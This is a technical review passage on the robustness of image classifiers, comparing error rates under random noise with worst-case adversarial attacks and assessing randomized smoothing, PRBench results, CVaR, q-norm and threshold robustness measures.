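The nearest error may belong to a different class from the errors that random noise produces. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". That rate predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024.

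The boundary can also be far from flat. Ford and colleagues examined Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resists small ℓ∞ perturbations but handles noise worse than an ordinary network. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When the noise instead changed isolated pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either dark or light, which removes changes too small to cross the threshold but magnifies those that cross it.

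Ford and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance is largest when the boundary is flat. However, the inequality limits only the distance from the noisy copies, not the distance from the original image. For example, a network could err only at distances above 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies lie that far out, and a typical copy is within 0.2 of an error, as the inequality requires. Yet the original image is 5.7 away from its nearest error, 25 times the distance given by the flat-boundary formula.

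Noise is still a useful check on an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared robust only because they masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But this check can reject a real defence. The digit network would have failed it, despite being more robust than an ordinary network to small perturbations.

### Scoring single images

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines an image's average-case robustness as the share of its noisy copies that keep the image's original label. If the network classifies the image correctly, this equals one minus the failure share.

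They add that a score below 1 proves that an adversarial example exists. This holds for noise confined to a ball, but their calculations use Gaussian noise, which can reach any point. Under Gaussian noise, every network that uses more than one label scores below 1 on every image, apart from trivial exceptions, and the misclassified points may lie far outside any ball of interest.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the score is Φ(m / (σ‖w‖₂)), which is Ford and colleagues' formula solved for the probability. With ten labels there are nine boundaries, and adding the probabilities of crossing each one would count some copies twice, because a copy can lie beyond two boundaries. Han and colleagues avoid this double counting by using a nine-dimensional normal distribution whose correlations reflect the angles between the boundaries.

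For a neural network, the method first replaces each decision boundary with a flat one. One version uses the scores and gradients at the image, and a more accurate version averages them over about five noisy copies. On a graphics processor, the two versions took 2 and 6 seconds to score 50 CIFAR-10 images, while plain sampling with 10,000 draws per image took almost 20 minutes. The estimates were closest to the sampling results when the noise was weak or when training had made the network smoother. Sampling can't check estimates of failure rates too small for 10,000 draws to detect, so those estimates rely on the assumption that the boundary is flat.

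The scores differ a lot between images. In one CIFAR-10 network, frogs were much more robust than aeroplanes. Images with low scores tended to have muted colours and an object that blended into the background. A small network trained to separate high-scoring images from low-scoring ones was right 92% of the time, but only 58% when the images were split by the original network's confidence. An image's visible features evidently predict its robustness to noise better than they predict the network's confidence.

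### Does a higher resolution make images easier to attack?

In the linear calculation, the gap between random and worst-case noise grows with the number of input values. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, studied how this number affects worst-case robustness in trained networks. They took three sets of images (vegetable seeds, food and pictures from ten AI image generators) and shrank each to four sizes, from 400 by 400 pixels down to 64 by 64, so that the number of input values varied from 480,000 to 12,288 while the content stayed the same. They then trained 192 networks across four architectures, with and without defences, and attacked each one.

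Their main measure is the mean squared change per input value that is enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each image size, this measure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest images to the largest. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension rises.

That conclusion depends on the unit. If we multiply the mean squared change by the number of input values and take the square root, we get the ℓ2 length, which went up.

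| Images | Mean squared change, 64 px | Mean squared change, 400 px | ℓ2 length, 64 px | ℓ2 length, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images are easier to attack under a per-pixel limit but harder to attack within a fixed ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 result doesn't hold for every network. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the AI-generated pictures, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 130 while the number of values rose only 39-fold, so the ℓ2 length of the change fell too.

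Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't test random noise. But if the boundaries are nearly flat, a longer ℓ2 distance means fewer errors from noise of a given strength per pixel. Larger images would then make the most robust networks look better under random noise and worse under an attack with a limit per pixel.

The cause of the trend is unclear. Some theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if the images in each class are spread widely enough over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the dimension rose. For classes that compact, the theorem they checked gives a negative lower bound on a probability, so it predicts nothing. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes from geometry and the data or from the way the networks are built.

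### Randomized smoothing

A flat boundary is only an assumption when one predicts the nearest error from the error rate in noise. Randomized smoothing makes the same formula a guarantee, but for a different classifier. Start with any network f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image the label that f gives most often to copies with Gaussian noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if f gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same label everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

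R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

If p_B is set to 1 − p_A, this becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is Ford and colleagues' distance for an error rate of 1 − p_A. With two labels, the proof has three steps:

1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The label of g stays the same as long as f still gives it to more than half the cloud.
2. Of all the base classifiers that give this label with probability p_A before the move, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
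3. For that classifier the probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The flat boundary is now the worst case, so any other shape gives g at least the same radius. Averaging over noise makes the probability change slowly as the image moves, so random draws at one point can support a claim about a whole ball. The network f has no such limit, and its label can flip between two neighbouring points.

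Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 99,000 out of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so R is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 1.15 can change g's answer, even though f mislabels about 1% of the copies. This guarantee is weaker than a verifier's proof because there is up to a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading.

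Certifying a larger radius at the same σ takes many more copies. If f labels all 100,000 copies "cat", the radius is only 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, all labeled "cat", and 5σ takes about 24 million. Raising σ also increases the radius, but makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3, using σ = 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

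The guarantee also covers only an ℓ2 ball, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these probabilities alone cannot certify anything larger. An ℓ2 ball of radius 3 around a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only about 2/255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that uses other kinds of noise to certify regions with other shapes.

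This guarantee does not cover the original network f. Suppose f mislabels an image and every point in a tiny ball around it, but is right everywhere else. In high dimensions, almost no noisy copies of the image land in that ball, so p_A is almost 1 and g gets a large certified radius around an image that f misclassifies. To get the guarantee, users have to run g, which classifies many noisy copies of every input and takes the most common label. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and returned no label 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

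## The same trained networks under both kinds of metric

Formulas for linear classifiers predict a wide gap between random and worst-case test results. To measure the gap in real networks, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 of them for the PRBench benchmark, using seven image datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. They scored each network under attacks and under random noise, using 100 noisy copies of each test image for the noise tests. The training radius was 8/255 on every dataset except handwritten digits, where it was 0.3. The noise tests also used larger radii, up to 0.12, or 0.45 for digits.

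### Five ways to train one network

The next table compares five training methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a mid-sized network. Three of them are familiar: standard training, corruption training with uniform noise, and adversarial training by projected gradient descent (PGD). The other two work as follows:

- CVaR training, the method of Robey and colleagues, draws 20 random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst of them.
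- AT-PR finds five adversarial examples for each image, picks the one with the largest region of errors around it, and trains on that. The aim is to remove the biggest pockets of errors.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Conditional noisy accuracy, 8/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% | 3 |
| Corruption | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% | 3 |
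| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 0% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 44.01% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% | 30 |

The five networks differ by at most about two percentage points under noise but by up to 46 under attack. When the standard network classifies an image correctly, it also classifies an average of 97.64% of the noisy copies correctly, but AutoAttack makes it misclassify every image. Corruption training reduces the average share of noisy copies misclassified from 2.36% to 0.88%, but AutoAttack still succeeds on every image.

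Zhang and colleagues compute accuracy under noise over correctly classified images only, but accuracy under attack over all images. The PGD-trained network's 46.34% of all images under attack is about 55% of the images it classifies correctly, and the 55% is the figure comparable to 99.63% under noise.

The CVaR-trained network scores zero under some attacks but not others. Its accuracy is 41.79% under a ten-step PGD attack, only nine points below the PGD-trained network, and 33.45% with 20 steps, but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack or AutoAttack. The likely cause is gradient masking, since the PGD attacks use the cross-entropy loss while Carlini–Wagner uses differences between class scores. Other networks gave similar results. For example, a ResNet-18 trained with CVaR on the street-view house numbers (SVHN) dataset scored 31.81% under the ten-step attack and 0.78% under AutoAttack.

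Robey and colleagues' own CVaR-trained network had 93.82% clean accuracy but only 0.71% accuracy under PGD attacks. The two teams' results may differ because they trained with different tolerances. Robey and colleagues found that a stricter tolerance raises accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy.

### Counting every image

To include misclassified images in the noise score, let a be the clean accuracy, c the conditional noisy accuracy, and r the share of noisy copies of misclassified images that the network happens to get right. Then

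noisy accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·r

PRBench gives a and c but not r. Since r can't be negative, a·c is a lower estimate of noisy accuracy over all images. For the five CIFAR-10 networks it comes to:

| Training | 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Corruption | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
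| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At 8/255, the order of the networks nearly reverses when scores are computed over all images instead of conditionally. AT-PR and PGD training have the two highest conditional scores and the two lowest scores over all images. For the PGD-trained network to match the standard one over all images, r would have to be at least 56%, which seems implausible for noise this weak. Standard training also scored well ahead when Robey and colleagues measured robustness over all images directly.

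The ranking reverses again as the noise gets stronger. At a noise level of 0.12, where each colour value can change by up to about 31 on the 0–255 scale, the standard network loses 48 points and the PGD-trained network loses only four.

But the product can be well below the true figure. One of Robey and colleagues' networks for house numbers, trained with the fast gradient sign method, classified 80.69% of clean images and 85.55% of noisy ones correctly. It must have classified many images correctly with noise that it got wrong without it, so small differences in these estimates mean little.

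### Should misclassified images count?

Robey and colleagues count every test image, including misclassified ones, when they compute threshold robustness. Zhang and colleagues noticed this in the code, called it a potential inconsistency, and left misclassified images out of their own scores. They argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong label under noise is only "robustly wrong", which is not a meaningful kind of robustness.

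Robey and colleagues' formula fails an image that always gets the same wrong label, because an image passes only if enough of its noisy copies get the true label. Such an image would pass under definitions like Zhao's, which compare the network's answer with its own earlier answer. Under Robey and colleagues' formula, the correction therefore removes failures from the denominator and tends to raise scores.

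Zhang and colleagues quote two papers in support. In the first, Li, Chen and Ho state that the robustness of a misclassified sample should be 0. A zero still counts in an average, so this supports Robey and colleagues' practice. In the second, Chen and Lee require the original of an adversarial example to be correctly classified. That is the usual definition, but it doesn't determine which images belong in the denominator of a score. Robust accuracy uses the same definition and still counts misclassified images as failures, as PRBench itself does in its results under attack.

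Scoring only correctly classified images instead of all images reverses Robey and colleagues' main result. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 scores at a tolerance of 0.01, before and after dividing by clean accuracy. The quotient is an upper bound on the score over correctly classified images.

| Training | All images | Correctly classified images, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.17% | 83.9% |
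| CVaR | 88.55% | 94.4% |
| PGD | 82.32% | 97.6% |

With the same networks and the same noisy copies of the images, CVaR training scores six points higher than PGD training when all images are counted, but almost certainly scores lower when only correctly classified images are counted.

Leaving out the misclassified images is defensible. Clean accuracy already accounts for those errors, and excluding them isolates the effect of noise on images the network classifies correctly. If a table also gives clean accuracy, readers can multiply it by the robustness score to recover most of the lost information.

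The conditional score can be very misleading on its own, though. One example is VGG-19, an older architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial logit pairing. This is a form of adversarial training that also pulls together the network's outputs on clean and attacked copies of an image. The resulting network has a clean accuracy of 60.22% and a conditional noisy accuracy of 99.40%, compared with 93.12% and 97.15% under standard training. Its conditional score is higher, but its estimated noisy accuracy over all images is 59.9%, compared with 90.5% for the standard network.

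The conditional score also tests each network on a different set of images, about 9,485 for the standard ResNet-18 and about 8,383 for the PGD-trained one. The images excluded because the PGD-trained network misclassifies them without noise are probably harder than average, which would give that network an advantage. Comparing the networks only on images that both classify correctly would remove this advantage.

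The score over all images suits users who want to know how often the network gives the right answer on a noisy input.

### Does noise robustness come for free?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise. This is fair for someone who already needs protection against attacks, because adversarial training also brings large gains under noise with no extra step.

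But PGD training has large drawbacks for someone who only needs protection against noise. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and takes ten times as long as corruption training. The next table compares the two methods over all images, again using clean accuracy multiplied by conditional noisy accuracy. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and the last two rows use subsets of ImageNet. The digit network is a small four-layer network, and the rest are ResNet-18s.

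| Dataset | Corruption, training radius | PGD, training radius | Corruption, largest radius | PGD, largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| House numbers | 95.8% | 89.9% | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 83.5% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 57.6% | 30.4% | 51.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 83.7% | 67.9% | 18.0% | 60.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.0% | 49.8% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
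| ImageNet-50 | 78.7% | 63.3% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

At the training radius, PGD training has the higher conditional score on all seven datasets. When the score is computed over all images, corruption training scores higher on six, and the two methods are too close to rank on the digit dataset. At the largest radius, PGD training scores much higher on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, but not on the other four.

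Even the CIFAR-10 result at large radii depends on the noise used in training. Corruption training with Gaussian noise, still limited to 8/255, gives 93.32% clean accuracy. When tested on all images with uniform noise, this network scores about 86.0% at a radius of 0.1, compared with 81.0% for the PGD-trained network, and the two are level at 0.12. Under Gaussian test noise, which is harder for all the networks, the PGD-trained network scores higher at both radii.

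The scores also depend on architecture. PGD training's 35-point lead on ResNet-18 disappears on ViT-L, a large vision transformer pretrained on other images, which scores about 86.7% at 0.12 after standard training and 85.6% after PGD training. AutoAttack still reduces the standard transformer to 0%, while the PGD-trained one keeps 43.05%.

I wouldn't rely heavily on corruption training either, since it doesn't always help. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on randomly perturbed images gave 91.15% accuracy on noisy images, compared with 91.31% for standard training.

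Handwritten digits are a partial exception to the claim even on the conditional score. Under Gaussian noise at the largest radius, the PGD-trained network scores 90.42%, while a network trained on Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, scores 99.52%. This fits Ford and colleagues' finding that an adversarially trained digit network can do worse under strong noise than an ordinary one.

### The generalisation gap

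Zhang and colleagues also report how much each score drops from training to test images. For noise at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the score drops 6.24 points with standard training, 4.83 with corruption training and 11.40 with PGD training. Accuracy under a 20-step attack drops 25.02 points with PGD training, a problem known as robust overfitting.

The 11.40-point gap presumably covers all images. It can't be a drop in the conditional score that PRBench tabulates, because that score is 99.63% on test images and the training score would have to be 111%. If the gap does cover all images, the PGD-trained network classifies about 95% of noisy training images and 83.5% of noisy test images correctly. Most of the drop would then come from ordinary mistakes on new images, and very little from the noise.

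The test scores already include the gap, so it isn't a further loss of accuracy. But the gap suggests that more training data might recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses.

To explain the larger gaps, Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between the average loss on new data and on n training images after T training steps:

gap ≤ 1/n + T · (2A² + nAB) / (C(n − 1))

A limits how fast the loss can change with the network's parameters, and C limits how fast its gradient can change. B allows for sudden jumps in the gradient, which can happen when a small change in the parameters makes a different perturbation the worst one. As n grows, the bound approaches T·AB/C, so the part due to B does not vanish. The corresponding analysis of CVaR and corruption training does not include B.

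This is suggestive at best, because a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger gap. Moreover, B equals 4βε + 2L, where β and L are constants of the network and ε is the radius. B is therefore still 2L at a radius of zero, even though adversarial training is then the same as standard training.

The loss of clean accuracy also varies between forms of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant called KL-PGD, whose attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities rather than the one that most raises the loss. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it gives 87.55% clean accuracy and 44.77% under AutoAttack, with a noise gap of 7.28 points. Its accuracy is higher than AT-PR's on clean inputs and under attack, and nearly as high under noise, and it takes about a sixth of the time.

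### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

A method from September 2026 starts from a bound on the failure share. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* states the bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the proof comes down to a short argument. Let m be the smallest loss at any point that the network misclassifies. A share p(x) of the noisy copies are errors, and each has a loss of at least m, so the average loss over all copies is at least m·p(x). Therefore

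p(x) ≤ (average loss under noise) / m

When a network misclassifies a point, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so with cross-entropy m is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. An average loss of 0.07 would therefore guarantee a failure share of at most about 10%.

Corruption training directly minimises the average loss under noise, so the bound is an argument for corruption training. The new method instead finds adversarial examples with a 100-step noisy gradient search, then weights each one in proportion to exp(−c × loss), with c = 0.42. The search favours high-loss points, and the weights are meant to cancel this bias. The paper proves that with enough adversarial copies of a single image, the weighted gradient approaches the gradient of corruption training.

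In practice, the method makes only one copy of each image and compares weights across images. With c = 0.42, an image with a loss of 10 would get 1.5% of the weight of an image with a loss of 0, so hard images would barely affect training. The paper therefore replaces 0.42 with 0.001, which raises that relative weight from 1.5% to 99%. With c = 0, the method would be unweighted adversarial training, and with c = 0.001 it is very close to that. A looser form of the bound still holds for the modified objective.

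The next table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise scores must be computed only, or almost only, on correctly classified inputs, because on CIFAR-100 the method scores 90.77% with only 53.54% clean accuracy. Clean logit pairing is also related to adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD attack | Noise, scale 0.1 | Noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.75% | 0% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
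| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% |
| New method, unweighted | 82.96% | 32.15% | 94.86% | 79.81% |
| New method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

At every scale, on both datasets and both architectures, the new method has a higher noise score than each of the eight existing training methods in the paper's main comparison. Some variants score slightly higher than the new method. On CIFAR-100 with a wide network, for example, PGD training with the new method's weights added scores 92.66% at a scale of 0.1, compared with 92.28% for the new method. In the table above, the new method leads PGD training by 0.3 points at a scale of 0.1 and 3.6 points at 0.2, but trails it by 13 points under attack. The ranking also depends on the denominator. When the score is computed over all images at a scale of 0.1, clean logit pairing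 is slightly ahead of the new method, at about 79.4% to 78.8%.

The paper attributes much of the gain to the weights, which it says hold back extreme outliers. I doubt this, because weights that differ by about 1% should hardly change the result. In single-step adversarial training of a wide network, the same weights also seem to have raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 0% to 42.63% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.60% to 76.46%. Chance is a more likely explanation than the weights, because single-step training is known to collapse in some runs and not in others. The paper gives one figure per network and doesn't report how much results vary over repeated runs. For PGD training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the weights lowered the noise score at 0.2 from 77.03% to 75.97%.

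The comparison also omits corruption training, which minimises the bound directly. Without it, we cannot tell whether the adversarial search is worth the roughly seven minutes it takes per pass through CIFAR-10.

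## Measures that lie between the average and the worst case

Rare errors barely lower noisy accuracy, but a single error anywhere in the ball makes an image fail under robust accuracy. Several measures have a parameter that sets how much rare errors count. To compare them, suppose 99% of an image's perturbed copies have a loss of 0.1, and the network misclassifies the other 1%, which have a loss of 5. The mean loss over the ball is 0.149 and the maximum is 5.

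### Raising the loss to a power

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a q-norm of the loss over random perturbations:

q-norm = ( average over random δ of L(x + δ)^q )^(1/q)

This norm has nothing to do with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm that sets the shape of the ball. At q = 1 it is the mean loss under noise. As q grows, the largest losses dominate the average, and for a continuous loss the q-norm approaches the maximum. For the example image it takes these values:

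| q | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q-norm | 0.149 | 0.51 | 3.15 | 4.77 | 4.98 |

The parameter q is easiest to interpret when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The q-norm for an image with failure share p(x) is then p(x)^(1/q), so a failure share of 2^(−q) counts as half an error. That share is about one in a thousand at q = 10 and about one in a million at q = 20. For the linear classifier's failure share of 4 × 10⁻²² to count as half an error, q would have to be 71. As q approaches infinity, every image with a positive failure share counts as a full error, which gives robust accuracy.

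Rice and colleagues use a smooth loss instead, so their values also depend on how confident the wrong answers are. Multiplying all the network's scores by 20 would change the q-norm without changing any predicted label. Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to a network's robustness. This objection is fair for a smooth loss, but less so for a loss of 0 or 1.

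Plain sampling gives poor estimates when q is large. With 500 draws and q = 1,000, the estimate is within 1% of the largest loss in the sample, so it misses any region that no draw has hit. Rice and colleagues use path sampling:

1. Draw perturbations at random from the ball.
2. Gradually favour harmful ones, by sampling in proportion to L^t while t rises from 0 to q.
3. Take the geometric mean of all the losses along the way.

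This works because the derivative of log(average of L^t) with respect to t is the average of log L among the points sampled at stage t. Integrating these averages from t = 0 to t = q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the q-norm. For the example image, 1% of the samples have the high loss at t = 0, about half at t = 1.2 and 99.9% at t = 3. The method moves between points by following the loss gradient with some added randomness, and bounces off the boundary of the ball.

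The next table gives the average results for three CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. Lower losses are better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Corruption | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The PGD-trained network ranks last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first at q = 100. For the standard network at q = 1,000, plain sampling with a similar amount of computation gave 1.216 instead of 4.991.

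Even 4.991 is far below the loss under attack. The sampler may have missed the worst regions, but the number of dimensions also contributes to the gap. All 3,072 values move in the attack's direction in only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the ball. If the loss were at its maximum throughout that region and zero elsewhere, the q-norm at q = 1,000 would be 12% of the maximum.

Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, which take only a few parameters. For these transformations, the standard network's q-norm at q = 1,000 was 4.889, close to the highest loss found, 5.625. That maximum came from sampling, so the true worst case may be higher. Still, the q-norm at the same q can be close to the worst case for one kind of perturbation and far from it for another.

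### Ignoring the worst perturbations or averaging them

Robey and colleagues start from a quantile, the loss that remains after ignoring a share κ of the worst perturbations:

quantile loss = smallest u for which Pr[ L(x + δ) > u ] ≤ κ

With a loss of 0 or 1, this equals 1 exactly when p(x) > κ, so its average over images is 1 minus threshold robustness. Users can interpret κ more easily than q because κ is the same tolerance as before.

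The quantile changes abruptly, though. For the example image it is 0.1 at κ = 0.01 and 5 at κ = 0.009. It also takes no account of how large the ignored losses are. For training, Robey and colleagues replace it with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst share κ of losses:

CVaR = minimum over α of [ α + (average of max(L(x + δ) − α, 0)) / κ ]

| κ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
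|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| CVaR | 0.149 | 0.198 | 1.08 | 5 | 5 |

For example, at κ = 0.05, the worst 5% of copies consist of 1% with a loss of 5 and 4% with a loss of 0.1, so CVaR is their average, 1.08. CVaR equals the mean at κ = 1, approaches the maximum as κ shrinks, and is never below the quantile.

The quantile at κ = 0.5 is the median loss, which can differ from the average loss even when the perturbation distribution is symmetric, because the losses themselves can be skewed. The example image has a median loss of 0.1 and a mean loss of 0.149, whatever the shape of the noise. Robey and colleagues incorrectly state that a symmetric perturbation distribution makes the two equal. Robey's later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), applies quantiles to a network's risk across environments instead of perturbations,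 and correctly requires the mean and median of the risks themselves to coincide.

CVaR is practical for training because finding α is a convex problem for any network, whereas finding the worst perturbation is not. But a small κ needs many draws. With 20 draws per image, minimizing exactly over α gives the largest of the 20 losses for any κ up to 0.05, so lowering κ below 0.05 has no effect. The largest of 20 random losses can be far below the worst case, which is consistent with CVaR-trained networks scoring 0% under AutoAttack in PRBench.

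With a loss of 0 or 1, CVaR becomes min(p(x)/κ, 1). An image with a failure share of 0.02 then counts as 0.4 of an error at κ = 0.05, while threshold robustness counts it as no error at all. This can reverse a ranking at the same tolerance. Recall networks A, with a failure share of 0.02 on every input, and B, with 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Their scores, each 1 minus the average loss, are:

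| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 86% | 93% |
| CVaR, κ = 0.5 | 96% | 90% |
| CVaR, κ = 0.05 | 60% | 90% |
| Threshold robustness, κ = 0.05 | 100% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 90% |

Estimates of both CVaR and the q-norm from small samples are too low on average, which makes a network look more robust than it is. If an image has a failure share of 0.01, its CVaR loss at κ = 0.01 is 1. An estimate from 100 draws is 0 if the draws contain no error, which happens 37% of the time, and 1 otherwise, so the average estimate is 0.63.

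### How strict is a small tolerance?

For a linear classifier and an ℓ2 ball, threshold robustness at radius ε equals robust accuracy at a smaller radius v. This v is the distance from the centre of the ball to a flat cut that leaves a share κ of the volume on the far side. An image fails exactly when the decision boundary is closer than v. With 3,072 input values, v takes these values:

| Tolerance κ | Equivalent worst-case radius v |
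|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04ε |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.09ε |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.13ε |
| 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 0.5ε |

Withstanding all but a millionth of the perturbations in a ball is therefore no harder than withstanding every perturbation in a ball with 9% of that radius. Any failure tolerance that a tester could check by plain sampling gives a measure close to the average case.

Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two normally distributed classes. For any fixed κ above 0, the best linear classifier's error under the threshold measure exceeds the lowest possible clean error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. At κ = 0 the gap does not shrink. They present this as an advantage, because robustness to most perturbations reduces accuracy very little, but it also makes the measure less useful as a metric, since a score so close to clean accuracy adds little information. A curved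 decision boundary could change the numbers, but the near-perfect noise scores of real networks have the same problem.

### Misclassified images that pass

*It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) points out a flaw in the threshold and CVaR measures. If the network misclassifies an image but gets 99.5% of its noisy copies right, the image still passes at κ = 0.01. This can happen in practice, since one of Robey and colleagues' networks for house numbers was more accurate with noise than without it.

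Bungert and colleagues repair the measure by always counting a misclassified original as a full error:

repaired loss = max( 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise, min(p(x)/κ, 1) )

The repair also lets the measure range from clean accuracy to robust accuracy. The original CVaR measure equals the mean failure share at κ = 1, so it ranges from noisy accuracy to robust accuracy, and no value of κ gives clean accuracy. In the repaired version, κ can exceed 1. As κ grows, p(x)/κ approaches zero and only the clean errors remain.

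Bungert and colleagues prove that the lowest original loss and the lowest repaired loss any classifier can achieve both approach the lowest adversarial loss as κ approaches 0. Their conditions allow uniform noise in the ball. For a particular classifier, the original and repaired losses can still differ. For example, a classifier that is wrong at exactly one of two data points and right everywhere around it has a repaired loss of 1/2 and an original loss of 0, however small κ is. Continuous scores rule out such isolated errors, so this difference matters little for neural networks.

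### Can a network learn to score well?

Training on an intermediate measure helps only if a good score on the training images carries over to new ones. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) studies whether it does for classifiers with two labels. The paper uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. When this dimension is finite, enough training data guarantees a nearly optimal ordinary error rate.

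For threshold robustness that guarantee fails. At every tolerance below 1, Raman and colleagues construct a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no algorithm can reliably learn if it has to pick a classifier from the family. The construction exploits the abrupt threshold:

1. Place many images so far apart that their balls do not overlap.
2. Give every classifier an error region in each ball with a share of exactly κ, so that every image just passes.
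3. For each combination of images, add a classifier with an extra sliver of error around those images and no others.

The slivers are separate, so the classifiers hardly differ in how they label individual points. But each sliver turns a pass into a failure, so every combination of passes and failures is possible. A classifier that passes on all the training images may therefore fail on many other images.

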